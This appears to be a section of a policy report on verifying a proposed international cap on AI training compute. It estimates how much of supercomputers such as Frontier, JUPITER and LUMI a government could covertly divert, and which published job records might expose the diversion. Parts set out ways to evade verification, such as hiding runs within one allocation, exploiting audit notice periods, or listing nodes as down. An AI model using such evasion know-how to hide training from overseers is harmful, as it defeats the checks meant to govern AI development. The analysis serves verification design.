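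These protections have several weak points. Usage figures are reported quarterly, so a run from January 1 to March 31 would end two weeks before the first report was due on April 15. The fixed damages for a breach are at most €1 million a year, which would not deter a government, although liability for deliberate misconduct is higher. Seven days is enough time to stop a training job and return the nodes to normal work before the auditors arrive, though they could still ask for the older records. Audit information is confidential, so it would go to European officials and not automatically to a verifier in Washington or Beijing.

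The largest gap is the national share, which a host country could use without taking any of the EU's time. Germany's half of JUPITER is about 2,950 GPU nodes, or 11,800 GPUs. Germany could use all of them for three months and still deliver every hour it owed to EuroHPC JU. German researchers would lose their time on the machine, but they would complain to their own government. The national share of a petascale machine is larger, at 65%, but those machines are too small for this to matter much. Vega in Slovenia, for example, has only 240 GPUs.

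So the split protects LUMI much better than JUPITER. It also protects against cheating by one state but not by the EU as a whole, because if the Commission and the host agreed to a secret run, the people in charge of the audits would know about it. The Commission and the host would still have to hide the run from the other states on the board, including some outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

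European users can also find out that a problem is widespread through the User Forum, which EuroHPC JU supports and where researchers from different countries discuss difficulties with the machines. Wood describes the forum's coordinating group as independent and says it meets monthly, with some EuroHPC staff attending. In 2025 the group's chair worked at Cambridge in Britain. If researchers in Kraków and Dublin both found LUMI unusable, they could easily discover that they had the same problem.

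The newest machines may make this harder. EuroHPC JU is building AI Factories, centres that combine computers designed for AI with support for companies. Wood expects their machines to have stronger security, with users isolated from one another in computing, storage and networking. This protects a company's data from its competitors, but it also lets users see less of what is happening on the rest of the machine. Most of the jobs will also be AI work, so a training run will stand out less.

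### Germany, Britain and Switzerland

Germany divides time on its largest machines through the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of the national centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching. The Gauss Centre invites proposals for large projects twice a year. In 2022, a large project was one that needed at least 2% of a machine's annual output (HPCwire's *GCS Highlights Large-Scale Projects Started in November 2022* (2022)). At that threshold, a machine can hold at most fifty large projects a year, and fewer once smaller projects have their share. A steering committee selects the large projects, and the Gauss Centre has published lists of them (insideHPC's *Projects Picked for Gauss Centre's Hawk and JUWELS HPC Systems* (2020)).

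A large German project gets 2% of a machine's time, a bigger share than most INCITE awards get on Frontier. A few dozen teams with shares that large would be quick to complain if they lost time, but Germany's federal and state governments fund the Gauss Centre, and it owes none of this time to any foreign authority.

Many smaller countries don't have a machine worth diverting. Norway's national programme served nearly 750 projects and almost 2,400 active users in 2025, but supplied only 4.98 million GPU-hours, equal to about 570 GPUs running all year (Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead*). A government with so little computing power would have to take computing time from many users to complete even a modest training run.

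Britain's main machine for general science in recent years has been ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, which opened with 5,860 nodes, or about 51 million node-hours a year. Two public research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for environmental science, divide most of the time. Much of it goes to consortia, large groups of researchers in one field who share an allocation. Each consortium has managers who stand between the centre and the individual users, and they can see when all of their members are falling behind. But ARCHER2 relies on ordinary processors, so it would be a poor choice for training a large model.

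The British machines that would suit that purpose belong to the AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers and companies time on AI supercomputers. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GPUs. Researchers can apply through open calls, but the government is more directly involved than it is with ARCHER2. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has priority access, and the government has backed the idea of programme directors who could steer computing time toward national missions. Officials could therefore easily explain a large, unusual and confidential AI project, and no foreign body owns part of Isambard-AI.

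Switzerland's national centre, CSCS in Lugano, belongs to the university ETH Zurich. Its main machine, Alps, has more than 10,000 GPUs. Academic groups compete for some of the computing time through peer review. Other parts of the machine serve particular institutions, including the national weather service, which runs its forecasts on Alps. CSCS divides the machine into separate virtual clusters, so each institution has something close to its own computer.

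A government would find it especially hard to divert computing time from a weather service, because forecasters need results several times a day and would raise the alarm within hours, whereas a physicist can wait a month. The government could leave the weather nodes alone, since they are a small part of the machine, and take time from the academic users instead. Switzerland's return to EuroHPC doesn't by itself give the EU body a share of Alps. European researchers had access to Alps's predecessor, Piz Daint, through an earlier European programme, as Scientific Computing World's *PRACE awards 2.45 billion core hours to research proposals* reported.

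### Japan

Japan's best-known supercomputer is Fugaku in Kobe, run by the state research institute RIKEN. It has 158,976 nodes, so it could theoretically supply about 1.4 billion node-hours a year. These node-hours aren't comparable with the American or European figures, because each Fugaku node has a single processor and no GPU. A Frontier node is roughly fifty times as fast on the calculations used in scientific simulations, and its advantage in AI training is probably larger.

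Researchers apply for time on Fugaku through the High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI), a national programme that also covers supercomputers at Japanese universities. Under a Japanese law on large shared research facilities, RIKEN operates the machine and a separate, outside foundation manages the selection of users, with expert reviewers judging the proposals. Some of the time goes to general research and some to companies. The education and science ministry, which pays for Fugaku, also supports its own programme of strategic projects.

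The government reserves another share of Fugaku for urgent public needs. In 2020, RIKEN and the ministry opened the machine early for research on COVID-19, including simulations of how droplets spread indoors. The weather authorities have since used it to test forecasts of extreme rain. A Japanese government would most naturally put a secret project in this share, because officials can choose its uses without a competition and the public already accepts that some needs are urgent. But emergency projects normally have a public purpose and visible results, so after a few months people would ask what this one had achieved.

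Because RIKEN runs Fugaku and a separate body selects its projects, secret training would leave at least two organisations with records that no longer matched. Both are Japanese and depend on the same ministry, so neither is as independent of Japan's government as EuroHPC JU is of Finland's. But outsiders can see more of Fugaku's normal workload than that of most supercomputers, because researchers have released data on millions of its jobs.

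### China

China has about a dozen national supercomputing centres, in cities including Tianjin, Guangzhou, Wuxi, Shenzhen, Jinan and Changsha. The science ministry gives a centre its national status, and the money usually comes from central, provincial and city governments. For example, Guangdong province and the city of Guangzhou helped pay for Tianhe-2, and Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi helped pay for Sunway TaihuLight. Universities have often run the centres. Sun Yat-sen University operates the one in Guangzhou, and Tsinghua University has operated the one in Wuxi.

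The local funders expect something in return, so besides serving universities and state research institutes, the centres sell time to local companies for work such as car design, oil exploration, gene analysis and film animation. Customers generally pay by the amount of computing they use, and some cities subsidise the bills. In 2024 China opened a national online platform that connects many centres and sells computing time and software. Some centres do military work, and the United States has put several of them on its list of organisations that need a special licence to receive American technology.

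A Chinese centre may therefore have hundreds or thousands of customers, and a diversion would affect them much as it would affect users elsewhere. But their claim on the machine is different, because a company that buys time by the hour has no annual award to use up. If the machine is full, the company can get a refund, move to another centre or rent computers from a cloud company, and the national platform makes that easier. A centre could free much of its machine just by accepting fewer new orders, and customers it turned away would have little reason to suspect anything.

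Far less is public about how Chinese centres divide their time. Unlike INCITE, they don't appear to publish regular lists of projects with the hours each one received. They also don't seem to publish job records that an outsider could check, or how much of each machine goes to research grants, paying customers and government work. Even the size of the newest machines is uncertain, because by 2025 China had gone several years without entering its most powerful new systems in the Top500 ranking. Without knowing how the machines are used in a normal year, a foreign verifier would struggle to recognise unusual use.

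Mixed funding offers some protection in principle, because a city that paid for a third of a machine would want to know why its companies could no longer use it. But the central government can overrule a city, and a city would take a great risk by complaining to a foreign state.

### Who has the strongest independent claim?

The ranking below first counts the authorities that have a right to time on the machine and that the host government can't give orders to. The number of users alone is a poor basis for ranking. Norway has thousands of users and a Chinese centre may have more, but their own government can overrule all of them. Where the count of authorities is zero, the order is a judgement based on how many separate bodies allocate the time and how much they publish.

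| Rank | System | Authorities outside the host government's control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LUMI | EuroHPC JU and ten partner countries | Audit results are confidential |
| 2 | JUPITER and similar EuroHPC machines | EuroHPC JU, and on some machines a few partner countries | The host controls about half of the time |
| 3 | Frontier and Aurora | None, but foreign researchers hold awards | One department owns the machines |
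| 4 | Alps | None, but several Swiss institutions have their own parts | Separate clusters limit what each user can see |
| 5 | Fugaku | None, but an outside foundation manages selection | One ministry funds both bodies |
| 6 | Isambard-AI | None | Government priorities can justify unusual AI work |
| 7 | Chinese national centres | None that is publicly known | Little information about normal use |

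The widest gap is between second and third place. To divert Frontier, the US government would have to silence or satisfy people who depend on the government for money, while Finland would also have to satisfy ten governments and an EU body that could take it to court. The order below that is much less certain. For instance, Alps could reasonably rank above Frontier because a Swiss university owns it, and the national government would first need the university's cooperation.

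The ranking is also nearly the reverse of a ranking by risk under an AI treaty. The United States and China would be the main parties to any agreement, and both have machines on which no foreign authority holds a share. Finland, which has the strongest safeguards, is among the countries least likely to attempt a secret training run.

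## How much of a machine would a forbidden training run take?

How many users a government would have to deprive of computing time depends on the size of the run it wants to hide. Five numbers determine how many FLOP a machine can put into a training run:

training FLOP = nodes × accelerators per node × peak speed per accelerator × training efficiency × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations an accelerator could do each second if it never had to wait for data. Training efficiency is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. Developers already multiply figures that include these two to show regulators how large their runs were. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing AI models for national use, reports its totals this way under the European Union's AI Act.

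Each node on Frontier has four MI250X accelerators, each with a peak speed of 383 trillion operations a second. At 30% efficiency, one node-hour gives 4 × 383 trillion × 0.30 × 3,600, or about 1.65 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. An award of 1 million node-hours is therefore enough for a run of about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

If the government took 80% of Frontier's original 9,400 nodes (7,520 nodes) for 90 days, the run would use 16.2 million node-hours and reach about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The 8,000-node run in the earlier examples is about 6% larger.

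### Are these inputs realistic?

The peak speed is AMD's figure for its MI250X chip at 16-bit precision, which stores each number in 16 binary digits instead of the 64 common in physics simulations. Neural networks can be trained with these less precise numbers, which the chip processes much faster. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* gives the whole machine a peak of about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at 64-bit precision, whereas 9,400 nodes have a 16-bit peak of 14.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A verifier who relied on the 64-bit figure, which supercomputer rankings use, would underestimate Frontier's training capacity by a factor of seven.

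Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes about 9,400 nodes in 74 cabinets, but the user guide now lists 9,856 in 77. With the higher count, 80% of the machine would perform 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days instead of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Efficiency is much less certain. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 38% of peak for a model with 22 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), 36% for one with 175 billion and 32% for one with a trillion. These were tests rather than complete training runs. The best evidence from a complete run is in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which describes a language model trained on 512 Frontier nodes, mostly in December 2024. That run achieved 27% to 33% of peak, so 30% is a good estimate for a run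 of that size.

But 512 nodes is only about 5% of the machine. When more accelerators work on one model, they spend more of their time exchanging results. *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured the effect on Frontier, using larger models as the number of nodes increased. Efficiency was 36% on 1,024 nodes, 32% on 2,048 and 22% on 4,096. No published test seems to have trained one model on 7,520 nodes. If efficiency at that size were also 22%, the 90-day run would reach 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the total could well be lower.

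Those tests timed only eight batches of data for each size, so they also leave out the time that a months-long run loses to failures and restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports on a much longer run, whose main training stage lasted about 23 days on up to 512 Nvidia chips. That stage averaged 21% of peak, although its best segments reached 31%.

Better software could raise the figure, but only up to a limit. According to *Democratizing AI*, even a simple operation like multiplying two large tables of numbers on a single Frontier chip reaches only about 65% of the advertised peak.

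Because efficiency drops as nodes are added, a government that could wait a few extra weeks would do better to take about a fifth of Frontier than to take most of it. Doubling the nodes from 2,048 to 4,096 increased the training speed by only 35%. In 90 days, 2,048 nodes would do 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 4,096 nodes would do 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

### Proposed limits and the largest runs

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. For comparison, they estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

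MIRI's draft would limit unmonitored clusters to sixteen H100s. The institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which three Frontier nodes would exceed.

Governments have set higher thresholds, though for reporting and safety duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An American executive order from 2023, revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Negotiators could adopt either figure as a cap.

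The largest commercial runs are bigger still. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates this year's leading runs at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's similar guess for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which he based on the company's total computing power. Outsiders made most of these estimates from indirect evidence, so any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

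The table converts these figures into time on Frontier. The two duration columns assume the government holds 7,520 nodes, and the last column compares the node-hours needed at 30% efficiency with the time Frontier's allocation programmes give out.

| Threshold or training run | FLOP | Node-hours at 30% efficiency | Duration at 30% | Duration at 22% | Comparison with allocated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
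| Draft treaty: monitoring begins | 10<sup>22</sup> | 6,000 | 48 minutes | 66 minutes | Less than 1% of a typical award |
| Draft treaty: ban begins | 10<sup>24</sup> | 600,000 | 3.3 days | 4.6 days | Slightly less than the median INCITE award |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 million | 13 days | 18 days | Two or three awards of 1 million |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.0 million | 33 days | 46 days | 93% of a year's discretionary time |
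| 90-day diversion | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16.2 million | 90 days | 123 days | Sixteen awards of 1 million |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 million | 11 months | 15 months | 93% of a year's allocatable time |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 300 million | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | Almost five years of allocatable time |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 10<sup>27</sup> | 600 million | 9.2 years | 12.5 years | More than nine years of allocatable time |

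### A cap of 10<sup>24</sup>

A government could break the draft treaty's ban within one ordinary project's allocation. The median INCITE award on Frontier in 2026 was 700,000 node-hours, so at least half of the 51 projects there had enough time for a forbidden run. Other users wouldn't wait longer than usual or lose any of their own allocations, so shared use could expose the run only if somebody checked what that project was doing.

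Projects of this size are also so close to the limit that the method of counting can determine whether they exceed it. *Democratizing AI* projected that a model with 80 billion parameters would need 25.5 days on 1,024 Frontier nodes, or about 627,000 node-hours, to learn from 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule, which *Thomson* uses as a cross-check, estimates training FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This gives 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, just under the limit. Multiplying the measured speed by the projected training time gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is over it.

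The difference probably comes from a memory-saving technique in which the software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later. A treaty would have to specify whether these repeated calculations count. Otherwise a government could argue that its run was legal and a verifier could argue that it was not, both with defensible calculations.

Ordinary research already passes the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All of Frontier could reach it in about 40 minutes. The speeds and token counts in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* imply that its main run took about 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and 100,000 node-hours. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 2.4% of Aurora, and each needed about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the six-times rule. The *EngGPT2* model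 took 5.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. All four models would have needed approval under the draft, so inspectors would have to handle a steady stream of legitimate academic projects.

### A cap of 10<sup>25</sup>

If the cap were ten times higher, a single award would no longer be enough. At the efficiency that *Democratizing AI* measured on 2,048 nodes, a run would need 114 days and 5.6 million node-hours to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would just fit within the director's yearly reserve of about 6.5 million node-hours, but other users would have a fifth fewer nodes for nearly four months. They would notice, but they would lose much less than the four-fifths lost in the 90-day diversion.

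The 90-day diversion would yield between 2.0 and 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well above this cap. That is about as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is thought to have used in training. But the diversion would take 16.2 million node-hours, two and a half times the director's reserve, so most of them would have to come from the INCITE and ALCC pools.

A newer machine can do the same work with fewer accelerators. In *Democratizing AI*, 6,144 GPUs on Alps in Switzerland trained slightly faster than 16,384 accelerators on Frontier (4,096 nodes). JUPITER in Germany uses the same type of chip as Alps. At 30% efficiency, the German half of JUPITER, about 11,800 GPUs, would reach 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, the same as 80% of Frontier would. Germany could therefore well exceed a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP using only its own share.

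LUMI is a much weaker candidate. It has the same accelerators as Frontier but fewer than a third as many nodes. The 90-day run on 2,400 nodes from the earlier example would break Finland's obligations to its partners but reach only about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below 10<sup>25</sup>.

### A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> or more

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take almost all the time Frontier can allocate in a year. At 22% efficiency it would take more than that, about 82 million node-hours, which is equivalent to all 9,400 original nodes running all year without a fault. A government could hardly describe this as a temporary queue problem, because the national research programme on that machine would have stopped.

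Frontier is too small for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run. Its peak speed equals that of about 14,500 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest centre at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. A government with 80% of Frontier would need more than two months for one such run.

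A state that wanted to compete with the largest commercial models would therefore use a company's data centre instead of taking a supercomputer away from its scientists. A diverted supercomputer is more useful for exceeding a cap set far below the current frontier.

### Slower runs and cheaper models

The 90-day length is an assumption, and a government could choose a longer run. A two-year run on 1,024 nodes would use 17.9 million node-hours and, at 36% efficiency, reach 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is 80% more than the 90-day run would reach at 22% efficiency, with only about a tenth more node-hours.

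A training run doesn't need its nodes continuously, because training software regularly saves the model so that the run can stop and resume. One team trained its model on 512 nodes in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, adding segments when computing time became available.

A slow run may still be a poor way to train a very large model. *Democratizing AI* projected that a model with 640 billion parameters would take 15 months on 1,024 nodes, almost eighteen times as long as the model with 80 billion, though it has only eight times as many parameters. This loss of efficiency may be avoidable, since the 2023 tests on Frontier kept 32% efficiency with a trillion parameters.

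The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a certain ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, or 60 million node-hours on Frontier. If the trend continued, a year from now it would take 20 million node-hours, the size of the whole ALCC pool, and a year later about 6.7 million, roughly the director's reserve. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same draft, they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of seven.

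The starting point of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is realistic. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic recently said most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than that, including the later stages of training. One commenter points out that the company's largest models may have used more. Another concludes that covert projects would be easier than assumed in some proposals for a pause. But Anthropic keeps many of its methods secret, so a government with a supercomputer and only published methods might need several times as many FLOP to match a Claude model.

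A government could also save computing time by starting from a model that someone else has released. The larger model in *Thomson* took 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. On Frontier at 30% efficiency, that would take about 280,000 node-hours, less than half of the median INCITE award. An agreement that counted only the new training would leave out most of the computing used to make the finished model.

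Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods, partly to keep the thresholds effective. Without such restrictions, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap. Each reduction would bring the smallest forbidden run closer to the size of an ordinary award of computer time, which a government can use without delaying other users.

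## What do published job records show, and would a diversion appear in them?

A forbidden run that fits within one award would look like any other busy project in a centre's records. A run that takes most of a machine would appear as either a very large entry or a very large gap. Some centres publish enough detail for an outsider to spot either one. A few records appear almost immediately, but others come out years after the jobs end.

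### Live status pages

The most immediate records are web pages where centres show users how busy a machine is. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility has a public page of this kind for Polaris, called the Gronkulator. On Argonne's earlier machines, the display listed each running job with its project's short name, number of nodes and elapsed time. NERSC's *Live Status (MOTD)* has columns for running jobs, waiting jobs and processor cores in use on Perlmutter.

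*Current System Load*, the status page for Cirrus, a smaller British machine, shows whether nodes were running jobs, free for jobs, reserved by staff for particular users, or down or under maintenance over the past day. A secret run's nodes would have to appear in one of these groups. If 80% of a machine's nodes stayed free, reserved or down for three months, regular visitors to the page would wonder why. If the same nodes appeared as running jobs, the plot would look normal, because a healthy machine is nearly full anyway.

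*Current System Load* has a similar plot for ARCHER2, the British general science machine. A note under the plot explains that the one long reservation serves small, short jobs. The centre also gives reasons for interruptions. In March 2026, when a certificate update overran its midnight deadline, staff posted an apology and promised more news in the morning. Before a three-day session for very large jobs in October 2026, they warned users that queues might be longer because nodes would be reserved. Users accustomed to such notices would expect one for a three-month reservation.

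ARCHER2 also publishes monthly usage tables going back to December 2021. In February 2026, 1,018 users in 118 projects used 3,895,584 node-hours. The machine's 5,860 nodes could supply at most 3,937,920 node-hours in 28 days, so the table accounts for 98.9% of capacity. Overlapping parts of the same job might inflate the reported usage a little. The remainder would keep only 63 nodes busy for the month. If the table is accurate, ARCHER2 had too little spare capacity that month for a large unlisted run.

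A run could still have been listed under an uninformative label. The table divides usage by software, and 28% of the node-hours belong to programs that the centre didn't identify or that users started without the standard launch command. That is equivalent to using about 1,600 nodes for the whole month. The unidentified programs were run by 525 users and 91 projects, but the table doesn't show how the hours were divided among them.

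### Argonne's job files

Argonne publishes much more detail, in files with a row for each job. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ANL-ALCF-DJC-AURORA_20260101_20260716.csv* (2026) covers Aurora from January 1 to July 16, 2026, the day the centre posted it. An edition the centre posted on May 16 also ran up to the day of posting. No other machine of this size seems to have public job files that come out soon enough to reveal a three-month run before it ends.

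Argonne Leadership Computing Facility explains the fields in a data dictionary. These are the most useful ones for finding a diversion:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Award category | Whether the job's time came from INCITE, ALCC or the discretionary pool |
| User and project numbers | Numbers that replace the real names but stay the same from job to job |
| Queued, start and end times | When the job joined the queue, started and finished |
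| Requested time and running time | How long the user asked for and how long the job ran |
| Nodes requested and used | The size of the job |
| Location | The part of the machine that ran the job |
| Reservation number | Whether the job ran inside a reserved block |
| Overburn hours | Hours that a very large job used after its project had spent its allocation |

The data dictionary lists no field for a job's scientific purpose, its software or the FLOP it used. The dictionary's examples come from Mira, an older Argonne machine, so some fields may be empty in the Aurora files.

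Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *DIM_MACHINE_STATUS* describes a companion file of outages, which lists when each outage started and ended and how many nodes were down. The file also separates scheduled from unscheduled shutdowns of the whole machine. With both files, an outsider can calculate how many node-hours the machine could have supplied on any day and how many its jobs used.

Frequent editions also make it harder to change past records unnoticed. Someone who saved the May file could compare it with the July file row by row, and the rows for January to mid-May should be identical apart from small corrections. The centre can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

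The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF Public Data* lists job files going back to 2008, so an outsider has many normal years for comparison. But publication can start late. In spring 2025, the facility listed outage records for Aurora from January 27 to April 30 but no job file, so an outsider could see when Aurora was down during those months but not who was using it.

### Research datasets

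Other job records are published as datasets for researchers who study scheduling, energy use or failures. They often have more detail than Argonne's files, but they are published too late for anyone to use them to stop a run.

| Machine | Jobs | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku (Japan) | About 24 million | March 2021 to April 2024 | June 2024 |
| Kestrel (United States) | About 11 million | August 2023 to December 2025 | April 2026 (latest version) |
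| Eagle (United States) | About 13.8 million | 2019 to 2024 | March 2026 |
| IN2P3 Computing Center (France) | 44.7 million | 2024 | 2026 |
| Anvil, Conte and Stampede (United States) | 20.9 million | 75 months | July 2025 |

The Fugaku dataset, *F-DATA* (Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, 2024), is the most relevant to an AI treaty. It records how many arithmetic operations each job performed, how fast the job moved data to and from memory, and how much power it used. The operation counts are about as close as public data get to the FLOP totals that an agreement would limit. A verifier could add them up for each project, although the counters may not treat the low-precision arithmetic of AI training in the same way as the arithmetic of ordinary simulations. The first release came less than two months after the last jobs it included, but the dataset covers nothing after April 2024.

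Eagle and Kestrel belong to the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. *NLR HPC Eagle Jobs Data and Additional Energy Metrics* covers the whole working life of Eagle, a 2,000-node machine, and includes measured energy use for many jobs. *NLR HPC Kestrel Jobs Data* is more recent and includes jobs on H100s, the type of chip the draft treaty uses as its yardstick. It also marks which jobs used Python, the main programming language for AI, though scientists use Python for many other things.

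Job records need careful reading even when nobody has tampered with them. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) describes a year of jobs from 945 users at a French centre for particle physics and astrophysics. One group submitted 35.7% of the jobs but used only 18.7% of the processor time, so an outsider looking for a dominant project should compare processor time rather than job counts. The centre closed for maintenance on four days, which explains some of the gaps in the records. Because of a reporting bug, 116 jobs appear to have started before they were eligible to run.

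*Fresco* (2025) combines job records from three American university machines with measurements of how those jobs performed. Its 75 months of data help show what normal use looks like, but such machines would be poor choices for a government that wanted to train a large model.

Argonne also publishes records of how programs use storage. Snyder, Carns and colleagues describe more than 600,000 logs from Polaris in *Expanding Community Access to Real-World HPC Application I/O Characterization Data Using Darshan*. A tool called Darshan writes a log of a program's file activity when the program finishes. Every night an automatic process hides the users' identities in a day's logs and adds the logs to a public collection. The public logs include each job's number, so an outsider can match a log with a row in the job file.

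### Large machines with no public job data

The most important gap in the published records is Frontier. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies, Incentive Structures and their Impact* (Maiterth, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested scheduling software on data from five supercomputers. Four of the datasets were public. The team, led from Oak Ridge, described the fifth, from Frontier, as proprietary. It contained only 1,238 jobs, extracted from records that the centre collects continuously. Oak Ridge therefore already has the data that a verifier would want, and could share them under an agreement without installing anything new.

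There doesn't seem to be a public job-level dataset for LUMI either. Cochard and Simon's survey of public datasets, which they don't claim is complete, includes none for LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER or Alps. The EU body receives monthly figures under contracts like the draft for mid-range machines, but the public can't check those figures.

CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, has been more open about Leonardo's predecessor, Marconi100, which had 980 nodes. The centre released a dataset from that machine, *M100 ExaData*, which covers 2020 to 2022 and, according to Cochard and Simon, totals 50 terabytes, including readings from hardware sensors. In France, the operators of Adastra have published 15 days of job records. Adastra comes from the same product line as Frontier and LUMI but has only 356 nodes.

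Some centres show job data only to their own users. In 2020, NERSC's *Job Logs & Statistics* required a login to see lists of running, waiting and completed jobs. This keeps out the public, but a verifier would need help from only one of the centre's thousands of users.

### What could an outsider check?

Suppose a machine with 9,400 nodes normally runs at 90% utilisation and its centre publishes files like Argonne's. Its jobs use about 203,000 of the 225,600 node-hours available each day (9,400 × 24). A government then takes 80% of the nodes for 90 days for a secret training run, which it leaves out of the published files. The remaining 1,880 nodes can supply at most 45,120 node-hours a day, so an outsider who adds up each day's jobs would see the total fall by more than three-quarters overnight. Over the 90 days, at least 14 million node-hours would be missing from the files.

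If the log lists the run under one project, the daily total would rise slightly, to about 221,000, because a long training run leaves fewer idle nodes than a mixture of small jobs. But that project would account for 82% of the hours during those months and more than a fifth over the whole year.

| Treatment of the run in the records | Node-hours logged per day | Largest project's share | Nodes listed as down |
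|---|---|---|---|
| No run | 203,000 | A few percent | A few |
| The log leaves it out | At most 45,000 | Normal | A few |
| The log lists it under one project | About 221,000 | 82% | A few |
| The centre lists the nodes as broken | At most 45,000 | Normal | 7,520 for 90 days |

The outsider could also look for long gaps on particular nodes. On a machine at 90% utilisation, a working node rarely stays empty for a week. The location field would show whether the missing hours were scattered across the machine, as they would be after many small faults, or came from one large block of nodes.

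Very large repeated jobs are another sign. A training run that stops and restarts may appear in the log as a chain of jobs with the same project number, a similar number of nodes and short pauses between them. Long simulations can leave similar chains, so the outsider could use this pattern only to decide which project to ask about.

Job records can also be checked against the announced awards. Aurora's INCITE projects were awarded 29.3 million node-hours for 2026. If they used those hours evenly through the year, they would have used about 15.8 million by July 16, and anyone can add up the actual figure using the award category in Argonne's file. A 90-day run on 80% of Aurora's 10,624 nodes would use about 18 million node-hours, six times the largest INCITE award on Aurora, so no announced INCITE project could explain it.

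This test is weaker for the rest of the machine. An outsider who lacks the node-hours for each ALCC project can compare only the programme's total with its pool of 16 million node-hours. The discretionary pool is about 5 million node-hours, and its projects may change during the year. Small overruns are also normal at Argonne, which is why the files have a field for them.

Slower diversions are harder to see. Omitting the 2,048-node run in the previous section from the log would lower the daily total from 203,000 to about 159,000. Omitting a 1,000-node run would lower it to about 181,000, an 11% drop that could happen by chance on a busy machine.

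Months of data would make a lasting fall easier to detect. If daily totals normally varied by about 10% and each day were independent of the last, the 30-day average would vary by only about 1.8% (10% divided by the square root of 30). A lasting fall of 11% would then be about six times the normal variation in that average. But quiet days tend to come together, for example around holidays, so the evidence would be weaker. An outsider would also need records from several earlier years to know what is normal for the season.

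None of these checks would catch a run just above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because no total or share would look unusual.

### Hidden names and missing rows

These checks are still useful when names are hidden. Argonne gives each project the same number every time, so an outsider can see when one project took most of the machine, but has to ask the centre which project it was. The National Laboratory of the Rockies hides more in its Kestrel data, also replacing job names, working directories and scripts with short codes. The Fugaku team used a language model to turn sensitive text into numbers. According to Antici and colleagues, this encoding can't be reversed but keeps information useful for prediction.

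Missing rows are a bigger problem. Maiterth and colleagues point out that one public dataset from Marconi100 leaves out so many jobs that it doesn't reflect the machine's full utilisation. Polaris users can keep their storage logs out of the public data by sending them to a private folder. An outsider who didn't know about these choices could mistake ordinary data cleaning for a diversion. And if a centre always left out its confidential work, a sudden increase in such work would look like a fall in use. Argonne's data dictionary has no field that counts withheld jobs.

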